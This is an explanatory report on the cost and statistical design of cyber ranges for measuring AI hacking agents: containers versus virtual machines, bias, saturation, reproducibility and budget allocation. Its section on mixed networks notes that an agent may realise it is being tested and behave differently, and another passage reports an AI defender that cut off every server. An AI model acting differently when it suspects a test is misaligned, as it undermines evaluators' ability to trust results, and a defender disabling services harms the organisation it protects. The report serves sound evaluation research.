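Certificates, which computers use to prove their identity, expire as well. By default, a Windows certificate authority gives domain controllers certificates that last one year. A running controller can renew its certificate automatically, but one stored in a snapshot cannot. If the snapshot is restored after the certificate expires, encrypted connections to the controller may fail until somebody renews it, and an agent could spend hours investigating the failure because it looks like a defence.

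Evaluators who rent a range also depend on its owner. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues cite the closure of Battlegrounds, Hack The Box's live attack-and-defence service. Customers never had a copy of the machines, so they could not have used snapshots or scripts to preserve the tests that ran on them.

Correcting a test can improve it but make new results incomparable with earlier ones. AISI plans to change how agents start on Zero Energy because of the router error. Only runs that begin from an equivalent position inside the network will be comparable with those from November. Repeating all 24 runs of the two Astra models on a corrected range would take 29 days on one copy. It would cost about $9,200 at the rental price of the 15-machine network, which is probably much less than Zero Energy cost to build.

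### How a container network changes

Container networks avoid Windows licences but also have a base-image problem. Evaluators usually refer to an image by a tag, such as "latest" or a version number. The publisher can move that tag to a different image at any time, so two evaluators with identical configuration files may test different software.

Packages can disappear too. A build file may name a vulnerable version of a web server to install from a Linux distribution's download site. Once the distribution has replaced that version, the build may stop with an error. If the file doesn't name a version, the build installs the repaired one without an error. This is worse because every model then fails to exploit the server, with no indication why.

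Even an identical image can behave differently after an update to the server's kernel. An exploit that targets the kernel may work one month and fail the next, even though nobody has changed the test network.

### How to keep a network the same

An image's digest is a code calculated from its contents, so unlike a tag, it always identifies the same image. Evaluators can pin their containers by giving the digest in the configuration file and keeping their own copy of the image in case the publisher deletes it. They should also record the server's kernel version.

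An evaluator can preserve a network of virtual machines by storing a snapshot of the whole network and the scripts that built it. The snapshot keeps details that nobody wrote down, but the licences and certificates inside it can still expire. The evaluator can use the scripts to replace an expired machine or build a newer version of the network, though they may not recreate the old one exactly. An evaluator who plans to use the network for a year or more needs the snapshot, the scripts and copies of the installation files that the scripts download.

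The evaluator should also run a scripted attack before every round to check that the intended route still works. AISI built Inspect Cyber partly because results were hard to reproduce and verify when each team wrote its own setup code. An evaluator who archives Inspect Cyber's task and network files together has a record of what changed between versions.

AISI built Zero Energy without a planned attack route, so at first there was none to check. Successful runs have since found some routes, and AISI could turn their commands into scripts. A separate script should test the defences, for example by checking that the endpoint protection still blocks a known malicious program. A successful attack script shows only that the network is still vulnerable, and an expired security product would make the attack more likely to succeed.

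### Withdrawn models and published solutions

Developers eventually stop offering their old models, and evaluators then cannot rerun them on a corrected network or with better agent software. The only way to prepare is to test each model thoroughly while it is available, including at a larger token budget than seems necessary, and to save the full logs.

Models with downloadable weights are safer as reference models because the evaluator can keep a copy. They can also be cheap. At the price AISI paid for DeepSeek V4-Pro, ten runs of 100 million tokens cost $12. If each took 21 hours, the Windows network would add about $620. But the reference model must be able to complete part of the attack, because if it always fails at the first host, the evaluator can't use it to detect a change in a later step.

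Published solutions, such as those that agents found online for Dante, also make a network less reliable for comparing models. Cutting off internet access stops an agent from looking them up, but a later model may have learned them during training. A rise in scores from one model to the next could then reflect memory as well as skill.

Evaluators can delay a network's entry into training data by keeping it private. However, the trials themselves can expose it, because the model usually runs on the developer's servers and everything the agent reads passes through them. An evaluator who wants to reuse a network therefore needs the developer to agree not to train on the trial logs. Keeping the network private also prevents other researchers from checking the result.

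### Spreading the cost of building a range

Public hacking tests now quickly become too easy for AI. In *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests*, Constantin (2026) cites a warning in Stanford's 2026 AI Index that tests meant to be difficult for years "are saturated in months". David Slater, a co-founder of the security company Armadin, said its agents had beaten every public hacking benchmark within four weeks.

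Models can also solve private ranges quickly. Zero Energy took five months of work, and the two Astra models solved it the first time AISI tested them. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that AISI had expected the range to last much longer, according to Constantin.

A trial is informative if the evaluator could not have confidently predicted its result. If a range costs a fixed sum to build, then:

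**cost per informative trial = build cost ÷ number of informative trials + cost of running one trial**

The cost of building Zero Energy is not public, so this example again assumes $200,000. On the monthly schedule above, the evaluator runs 30 trials a month at about $213 each for tokens and machines.

| Months before saturation | Informative trials | Build cost per trial | Total per trial |
|---|---|---|---|
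| 24 | 720 | $278 | $491 |
| 12 | 360 | $556 | $769 |
| 6 | 180 | $1,111 | $1,324 |
| 1 | 30 | $6,667 | $6,880 |

If models solve the range after one month, each informative trial costs 14 times as much as it would if the range had lasted two years. Keeping the range useful for a second month would save more than $3,300 per trial, while free machines would save $45. An evaluator choosing between containers and virtual machines should therefore consider which will make the test last longer before comparing rental prices.

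The calculation undervalues Zero Energy because it treats all informative trials as equally valuable. The first few successes there showed that a model could break into a hardened network without a planted route. That result may have justified the whole cost of the range, even though the last few of GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve successes added little.

Long build times make early saturation more likely. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks that models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. At the estimated rate, models can handle tasks about twice as long by the end of a five-month build. If designers aim just beyond the best current model, the next model will probably be able to solve the range by the time they finish it.

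Overlapping tests of different difficulty reduce this risk. GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on Irregular's short network attacks, so they could not measure further progress. On the longer scenarios in CyScenarioBench, Astra's average success rate was 59 per cent, up from 27 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular's FrontierCyber, which tests models on finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware, had an "Elite" level that neither model could solve.

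### What a solved range is still good for

A range that one model always solves can still be difficult for others. AISI expects to test models from other developers, and Zero Energy could show when each of them, or a model with downloadable weights, reaches the same level. The range could therefore stay useful well beyond its first month.

The two Astra models still differ in speed and cost on Zero Energy, where GPT-6.2 Astra's median run was 2.8 times as fast as GPT-6 Astra's and cost 39 per cent as much. Such comparisons need some care, because elapsed time also depends on how busy the model service and the range's servers are, and developers can change their prices. Token counts avoid both problems, though different models may split the same text into different numbers of tokens.

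A solved range is also useful for regression tests, which check whether a change has made something worse. If a model succeeded in all twelve runs without its safeguards, and then in seven or fewer of twelve runs with them on, the drop would be statistically significant. The twelve runs with safeguards would cost about $2,600. The same method can reveal a fault in new agent software or an overcrowded server, since a model that normally succeeds every time has few other reasons to start failing.

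Evaluators can also make an old range harder. For collections of individual vulnerabilities, this can be as simple as replacing old flaws with recent ones. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws, but 39 per cent on a version rebuilt with vulnerabilities from the previous three months. The newer vulnerabilities may also have been harder, which could explain part of the gap. Earlier models have no score on the rebuilt test until somebody runs them on it.

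On a corporate range, AISI could turn on the Windows protections missing from Zero Energy or add a defender. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tested AI defenders on two MHBench networks. When a single defender had administrator access to every machine, the attacker, Claude Opus 4.6, captured no flags on either network, down from six and 20 without a defender. Using Opus 4.6 as the defender cost $2.81 on the smaller network and $1.31 on the larger.

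Part of this success came from firewall rules that made every server on the larger network unreachable, which would also have stopped a real company from working. An evaluator would have to require the defender to keep the services running and check that it did.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues argue that defended ranges will stay difficult because better models improve both sides. But if both sides improve, the attacker's success rate could stay constant even as its ability increases greatly. Measuring the attacker's progress therefore requires the same defender every time, and the defending model's developer may withdraw it. Evaluators can avoid that problem by running a model on their own hardware, if it defends well enough. The researchers' smaller local model matched Opus 4.6 as a defender on the two MHBench networks, but on the company network with a Windows domain, the attacker took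 over as many hosts as it did with no defender.

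## When is a cheaper, less faithful network the better choice?

Several rough container networks can be better than one realistic range for estimating how well a model would do against company networks in general. But if the goal is to estimate how often it can break into one particular network, a dozen trials on a faithful copy can be as good as a thousand on an imitation.

### Bias and random error

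A container imitation may be easier or harder to attack than the network it stands for. The gap between a model's long-run success rates on the two is the imitation's bias. Extra trials reduce only the random error:

**mean squared error = bias² + variance ÷ number of trials**

For pass-or-fail trials, the variance is p × (1 − p), where p is the true success rate on the network under test. An estimate's typical error is the square root of its mean squared error. Computer modelling has the same trade-off. Replacing a model that needs a lot of computation with one that needs little can cut variance but adds bias, according to *Analytically Optimal Sample Allocations for Nested Multivariate Multifidelity Control Variate Estimators* (2026).

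Suppose a model succeeds in 50 per cent of trials on a network of virtual machines and 65 per cent on a container version. After 1,000 container trials, the random error is only about 1.5 points, but the typical error is still 15 points. Eleven trials on the virtual machines do equally well. The table shows how many it takes to match an unlimited number of container trials:

| Bias of the container network | Trials needed at a true rate of 50% | Trials needed at a true rate of 10% |
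|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 100 | 36 |
| 10 points | 25 | 9 |
| 15 points | 11 | 4 |
| 20 points | 6 | 2 |

A cheap network doesn't make the trials cheap if the model is expensive. At GPT-6.2 Astra's token cost on Zero Energy, 1,000 container runs would cost about $171,000, and 11 runs on Windows virtual machines about $2,300. A budget of $2,600 covers 15 container runs or 12 virtual machine runs, so the container network gives the better estimate only if its bias is below about 6.5 points.

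If memory is the limit, the 512 GB server described earlier can finish 30 runs on virtual machines in four days, or 366 in containers. But the containers give the better estimate only if their bias is below about 9 percentage points.

These figures are based on the assumption that the virtual machine network is perfectly faithful, but no range is. Zero Energy's missing protections and router error, for example, bias its results by an unknown amount.

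### One network or many

The comparison changes when an evaluator wants to know about company networks in general, because results also vary from one network to the next. In Miller's example, ten trials on a single network give a standard error of 32 points, and three trials on each of eight networks give 13. If the eight are container networks with a shared bias of 15 points, the typical error is 20 points, still far below 32.

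An evaluator would need three unbiased virtual machine networks, with ten trials on each, to do better than the eight container networks. If each took as long to build as Zero Energy, building all three would take 15 months of work. The containers' advantage shrinks if real networks vary less than those in Miller's example, or if the eight container designs are similar to each other.

### What is known about the bias

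Evaluators seldom measure the bias that a less faithful network introduces, because they would have to build the same attack twice. Saika, Du and Piplai (2026), in *Crossing the Cyber Divide*, point out that researchers have no agreed numerical measure of fidelity for cyber environments. Few studies appear to report success rates for the same attack on both containers and virtual machines. The nearest evidence comes from simulators, which represent a network as a list of hosts and their states without running any real software.

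Saika and colleagues trained attack agents in one simulator and tested them in others. These agents learn by trial and error to choose from a short list of actions. One agent won 99.1 per cent of its attempts in its training simulator and 47.4 per cent in another. A second agent, trained with an extra step that made data from the two simulators look alike, won 60.5 per cent in the first and 45.2 per cent in the other. The first agent's lead therefore fell from 38.6 percentage points to 2.2.

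The tasks in the two simulators differ, so the first agent's 52-point drop does not measure bias alone. Saika and colleagues also compared the kinds of action their agents chose with those chosen by an agent that attacked an emulated network built from containers and virtual machines. They left full tests on that network for later.

An earlier project, *NASimEmu* (2023), trained an attack agent in a simulator and then ran it on ten virtual hosts. The agent still worked, although some actions that would have succeeded in simulation failed because of unreliable connections. The check was qualitative, so it doesn't estimate the bias.

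A team at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Sweden tested the same designs of automated defender in a simulator and on a cyber range. *The MAL Simulator* (Nyberg, Berglund and colleagues, 2026) reports the simulator results, and *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* reports those from the range, which had 37 virtual machines and simulated employees. The average scores combine the damage from the attack with the disruption from the defence, so lower is better. On the range, one attacker headed for a chosen target and the other explored more randomly.

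| Defender | Simulator, no false alarms | Simulator, false alarms | Range, targeted attacker | Range, exploring attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 81,009 | 81,336 | 2,883 | 10,875 |
| Follows a simple rule | 6,147 | 61,653 | 9,525 | 12,157 |
| Trained without false alarms | 6,501 | 62,453 | 13,205 | 14,270 |
| Trained with false alarms | 9,614 | 60,355 | 5,812 | 8,597 |

The simulated attacks ran for longer than those on the range, so the sizes of the costs can't be compared, but the order of the defenders can. Doing nothing was the worst choice in the simulator, but on the range it was the best choice against the targeted attacker and the second best against the other. The three active defenders ranked in the same order in the simulator as on the range when the simulator included false alarms. Without false alarms, the active defender that did best on the range came last of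 the three in the simulator.

The simulator and the range had different attackers, which may explain part of the disagreement. Nyberg and colleagues did not test the simulator's accuracy because they would have needed to reproduce the range's attacker in the simulator.

An evaluator can't assume that a bias is the same for every task. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites tests of customer service agents with simulated and real customers. The agents' success rates in simulation were too low on hard tasks and too high on moderately difficult ones, so subtracting a fixed correction would have made some results less accurate. Success rates also varied by up to 9 points depending on which model played the customer.

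*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) found that AI agents consistently show higher rates of unsafe behaviour in more realistic tests than in less realistic tests of similar risks. This suggests that unrealistic tests can understate a danger. But those tests don't involve breaking into networks, so results from a container network could understate or overstate the danger.

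Virtual machines can remove only part of the bias. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (2026) divides the gap between test and reality into flaws in reproducing the machines and flaws in modelling the task, and stresses the behaviour of users and attackers. Some of Liu and colleagues' container networks have an AI defender that reacts to failed logins and noisy scans. For a question about avoiding detection, these networks may be more faithful than unmonitored virtual machines.

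### Screening in containers

Evaluators often test every model on cheap tasks and use the expensive network only for the most capable ones. Suppose an evaluator has ten models and can screen each for $500. Running all ten on the Windows network, twelve times each at GPT-6.2 Astra's costs, would take about $25,600. If three models pass the screen, screening all ten and running only those three on the network would take about $12,700.

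AISI and Irregular both test models on short tasks and long scenarios. Sanz-Gómez and colleagues use Docker containers for the practical exercises in their broad benchmark, partly so that other researchers can reproduce the results.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tested their agents on three increasingly realistic sets of networks, all using virtual machines or rented labs. The first set included a lab with two Windows machines. Claude Opus 4.5 fully solved that lab in 77 minutes, so the lab could not have shown which of the strongest models was better. Their smaller local model captured only one of Dante's 27 flags and none on MHBench. They used Opus 4.6 as the attacker in all later experiments with defenders.

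Screening goes wrong when the expensive network requires an ability that the cheap one doesn't test. The local model defended well on MHBench, where closing off the servers was enough, but on the company network it failed to replace stolen passwords and locked itself out of machines. An evaluator can check for this by occasionally taking a model that failed the screen and running it on the expensive network.

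### Mixed networks

An evaluator can also put containers and virtual machines in the same network. The emulator that Saika and colleagues used supports both. Virtual machines make sense wherever the attack depends on the operating system, such as Windows domain controllers or a Linux host with a vulnerable kernel. Web servers, databases and decoys can usually be containers if the attacker only needs to reach the service.

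A 15-host network of 5 Windows machines and 10 containers costs about $18 in machines and licences for a 15.4-hour trial, compared with $45 for all Windows machines and $3 for all containers. The mixed network also uses less memory than the all-Windows one, but tokens still cost $168 at GPT-6.2 Astra's rate, so the total cost is only about 13 per cent lower. An agent that notices it is in a container on what should be an ordinary company server may also realise it is being tested and start to behave differently.

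### Starting partway through an attack

An evaluator who wants to test the later stages of an attack can start the agent partway through. Suppose an attack has three stages of five hours each, and the agent passes 50, 40 and 30 per cent of the time when it reaches them. Only one full trial in five reaches the third stage. Ten attempts at that stage therefore take about 50 full trials and 425 range-hours, compared with 50 range-hours if the agent starts there.

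The evaluator can then multiply the three rates to estimate the chance of completing the whole attack, which is 6 per cent here. This assumes that the agent does equally well at a stage however it got there. An agent that has got through the earlier stages may know passwords and the network's layout, but it may also have used most of its tokens.

AISI's ranges start after the first break-in, and Liu and colleagues test break-ins through web applications separately from attacks inside a network. Liu and colleagues also give the model hints, which have a similar effect to a head start. The fullest hints described the weaknesses and raised GPT-5.5's average success rate inside the networks from 31.7 to 46.3 per cent. The model still failed on more than half of the targets, so finding the weaknesses was not the only obstacle.

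Giving agents a head start can also skip the step that matters most. In one of Liu and colleagues' networks, agents broke into a company wiki but failed to search it for the passwords that led to the next system. Starting them with those passwords would have tested the rest of the route but hidden why they failed.

### Stopping early

If the first few trials are enough to answer the question, the evaluator can skip the rest. The evaluator has to fix the stopping rule in advance, because stopping whenever the results look interesting makes false conclusions more likely. A standard method is the sequential probability ratio test, which compares how likely the results are under two possible success rates.

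Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model succeeds about 20 or about 60 per cent of the time. A success is three times as likely at the higher rate, and a failure is half as likely. The evaluator therefore starts with a score of 1, triples it after each success and halves it after each failure. The evaluator stops and chooses the higher rate if the score reaches 16 or above, or the lower rate if it falls to 0.21 or below. These limits keep the chance of wrongly choosing the higher rate to about 5 per cent, and the chance of wrongly choosing the lower one to about 20 per cent.

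The test can stop after three successes or three failures in a row. On average, it takes about five trials if the true rate is 20 per cent and seven if it is 60 per cent, while a test with a fixed number of trials needs ten. Robotics researchers use similar methods to compare robots with fewer physical trials, as Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) note in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*.

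Early stopping works best when trials run one after another. If all ten start together on ten copies of the network, most of the machine time and tokens will have been used by the time the first results arrive. Early stopping also gives a poor estimate of the success rate. If a test stops because the first three trials succeeded, the measured rate is 100 per cent, but the model's true rate could be much lower.

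### Simulation for training

Simulation is most useful when an agent needs far more practice than a real network can provide. The KTH team trained each defender on 2 million simulated steps, and training two of them together took about two hours on one computer. On the range, the defenders checked for new events every 30 seconds. At that rate, 2 million steps on one copy of the range would have taken nearly two years.

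The team used the range only for testing. It ran 134 attacks of two hours each and let the network settle for half an hour after every restore, which took about 335 hours on the range, or two weeks. That was long enough to find that doing nothing was often a good strategy, which had not shown up in the simulator.

The range had faults too. One left the automated attacker almost harmless for some rounds, and the team credited the defenders with stopping it. They noticed the fault only when they ran the test without a defender. After that, they started each day with an undefended attack to check that the attacker still worked.

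A simulator with a short list of actions is poorly suited to testing a language model, which writes real commands and needs real output. Another model can simulate the output, but this adds its own errors. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* cites a false positive rate of 31.2 per cent for safety tests that simulate output this way.

### Splitting a budget between two versions

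Some tasks can exist in both forms, such as an attack on a group of Linux servers. An evaluator can run many of these tasks in containers, run a random selection of them on virtual machines as well, and use the overlap to correct the bias:

**estimate = average on virtual machines + b × (average of all container results − average of container results on the overlapping tasks)**

The weight b depends on how closely the two versions agree, and in the simplest method it is 1. Suppose a model succeeds on 40 per cent of a set of tasks on virtual machines and 55 per cent of the same tasks in containers, but on 50 per cent of all the container tasks. The shared tasks were 5 points easier than average in containers, so the method subtracts 5 from 40 and estimates a 35 per cent success rate for the full set on virtual machines. The 15-point gap between the two versions cancels out.

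Zanoni, Geraci and colleagues (2023), in *Improved multifidelity Monte Carlo estimators based on normalizing flows*, give the best way to divide a budget when one version is cheap and the other costly:

**cheap results ÷ costly results = √[C × r² ÷ (1 − r²)]**

C is the cost of a result on virtual machines divided by the cost of a result in containers. The correlation r measures how closely results on the two versions rise and fall together across tasks.

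If C is 16 and r is 0.8, the rule gives about 5.3 container results for each virtual machine result. A budget that would pay for 40 virtual machine results alone then pays for 30, plus 160 container results, 30 of which are for the same tasks run on virtual machines. This split cuts the variance by 36 per cent, which makes the estimate as precise as one from about 62 virtual machine results alone.

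With real prices, the gain is often smaller. It depends on this condition, which follows from Zanoni and colleagues' variance formula (they print it with r in place of r²):

**r² > 4C ÷ (1 + C)²**

C is about 6 for a 15.4-hour attack on 15 Linux hosts with DeepSeek V4-Pro, whose tokens are very cheap. The method then needs a correlation above 0.7, and a correlation of 0.8 reduces the variance by only 14 per cent. With GPT-6.2 Astra, C is about 1.1 because tokens make both versions expensive. The correlation would have to exceed 0.998, so the evaluator should spend the whole budget on virtual machines.

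The cost of building tasks can reverse this conclusion. C may be far above 16 if each new virtual-machine task takes months to build and a program can generate the container tasks, as Jiang and colleagues' program can. The evaluator still has to choose the overlapping tasks without favouring those that are easy to convert, and make a container version of each.

A high correlation is also hard to get from pass-or-fail trials, because many of their outcomes depend on luck. In Miller's example, single trials on two identical networks have a correlation of only 0.33 across tasks. Averaging ten trials on each task raises it to 0.83. A correlation of 0.8 between containers and virtual machines is therefore optimistic, even if each result is an average of ten trials. Repeating trials on one network doesn't help, because the method relies on differences between tasks.

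The evaluator has to estimate the correlation from a pilot, and a small pilot can be far off. If ten tasks give a correlation of 0.8, the true value could plausibly be from 0.34 to 0.95. A poor estimate of the correlation wastes money but doesn't bias the final estimate, provided that the overlap is random and the evaluator sets b without using the same results. Even a weak correlation can be useful if the cheap version is cheap enough. *Multifidelity linear regression for scientific machine learning from scarce data* (2024) mentions a correlation as low as 0.38 in space telescope engineering, for which the condition above requires C to be at least 26.

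Robotics gives an idea of the saving to expect. Badithela and colleagues paired a small number of real robot trials with simulations of the same tasks, then added many more simulations. This let them reach the same precision with 20 to 25 per cent fewer real trials. In one case they describe, the simulator was too inaccurate to help.

An evaluator can do better by using virtual machines more often for tasks where containers are likely to be wrong. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) works out how often to pay for an accurate measurement when a cheap one is available. Its method is more likely to choose a task for accurate measurement when the cheap one has a larger expected error, and rarely chosen tasks then get more weight in the calculation. Tasks that depend on the kernel would run on virtual machines more often than attacks on a web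 server. *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) extends the approach to several measurements with different costs, so an evaluator could combine a simulator, containers and virtual machines.

All these methods estimate the success rate on the virtual machines. If those differ from real company networks, the corrected estimate inherits the difference.

### Choosing by purpose

Liu and colleagues argue that the shortage of open, reproducible networks makes new dangers harder to notice early. Anyone can rerun their published networks, while outsiders have to trust AISI's account of its private ranges. When runs are cheap, researchers can also repeat an experiment after a surprising result or find which change in the agent software caused it.

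Ghanem thought the biggest benefit of realistic ranges was that AISI could test the kinds of systems it was worried about instead of stand-ins. Defenders could also use the logs to learn what an AI attack looks like on a company network. They would learn little about detecting an agent that steals Windows credentials from a thousand runs on Linux containers. These arguments mostly concern different uses of a test, so the better network depends on what the evaluator wants to learn.

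A faithful network is worth its cost when the goal is to show that an attack is possible, because one genuine success is enough and critics will ask whether it depended on an unrealistic shortcut. Researchers can first use containers to find out which models and agent software are worth a long trial.

Containers are suitable for ruling out a capability if the evaluator makes the imitation easier than the real target, for example by removing defences, giving hints and starting the agent inside the network. A model that still fails probably can't complete the harder version. At 85 minutes a trial, a server running 61 copies of the network could finish in about ten hours the 368 trials needed to put the model's success rate below 1 per cent, if the model service can handle the load. But the failures are weak evidence if the container version blocks an attack that would work on a real machine,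 so a scripted attack has to succeed there first.

Containers can work well for ranking models even if their scores are wrong, because a bias that affects two models equally doesn't change the difference between them. In that case, running more trials makes the ranking more reliable. But the ranking can be wrong if the bias favours one model, such as a model that is good with Linux and weak with Windows. Running the top two or three models on virtual machines can reveal a large reversal in the ranking, but not a small one.

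Container networks are easier to keep unchanged than Windows ones, which helps when tracking models over time, but their bias can still change as models improve. If a container network understates success on hard tasks and overstates it on moderate ones, as the simulated customers did, a model will appear to improve faster than it does as hard tasks become moderate for it. Repeating a few trials on virtual machines once or twice a year could help the evaluator notice this.
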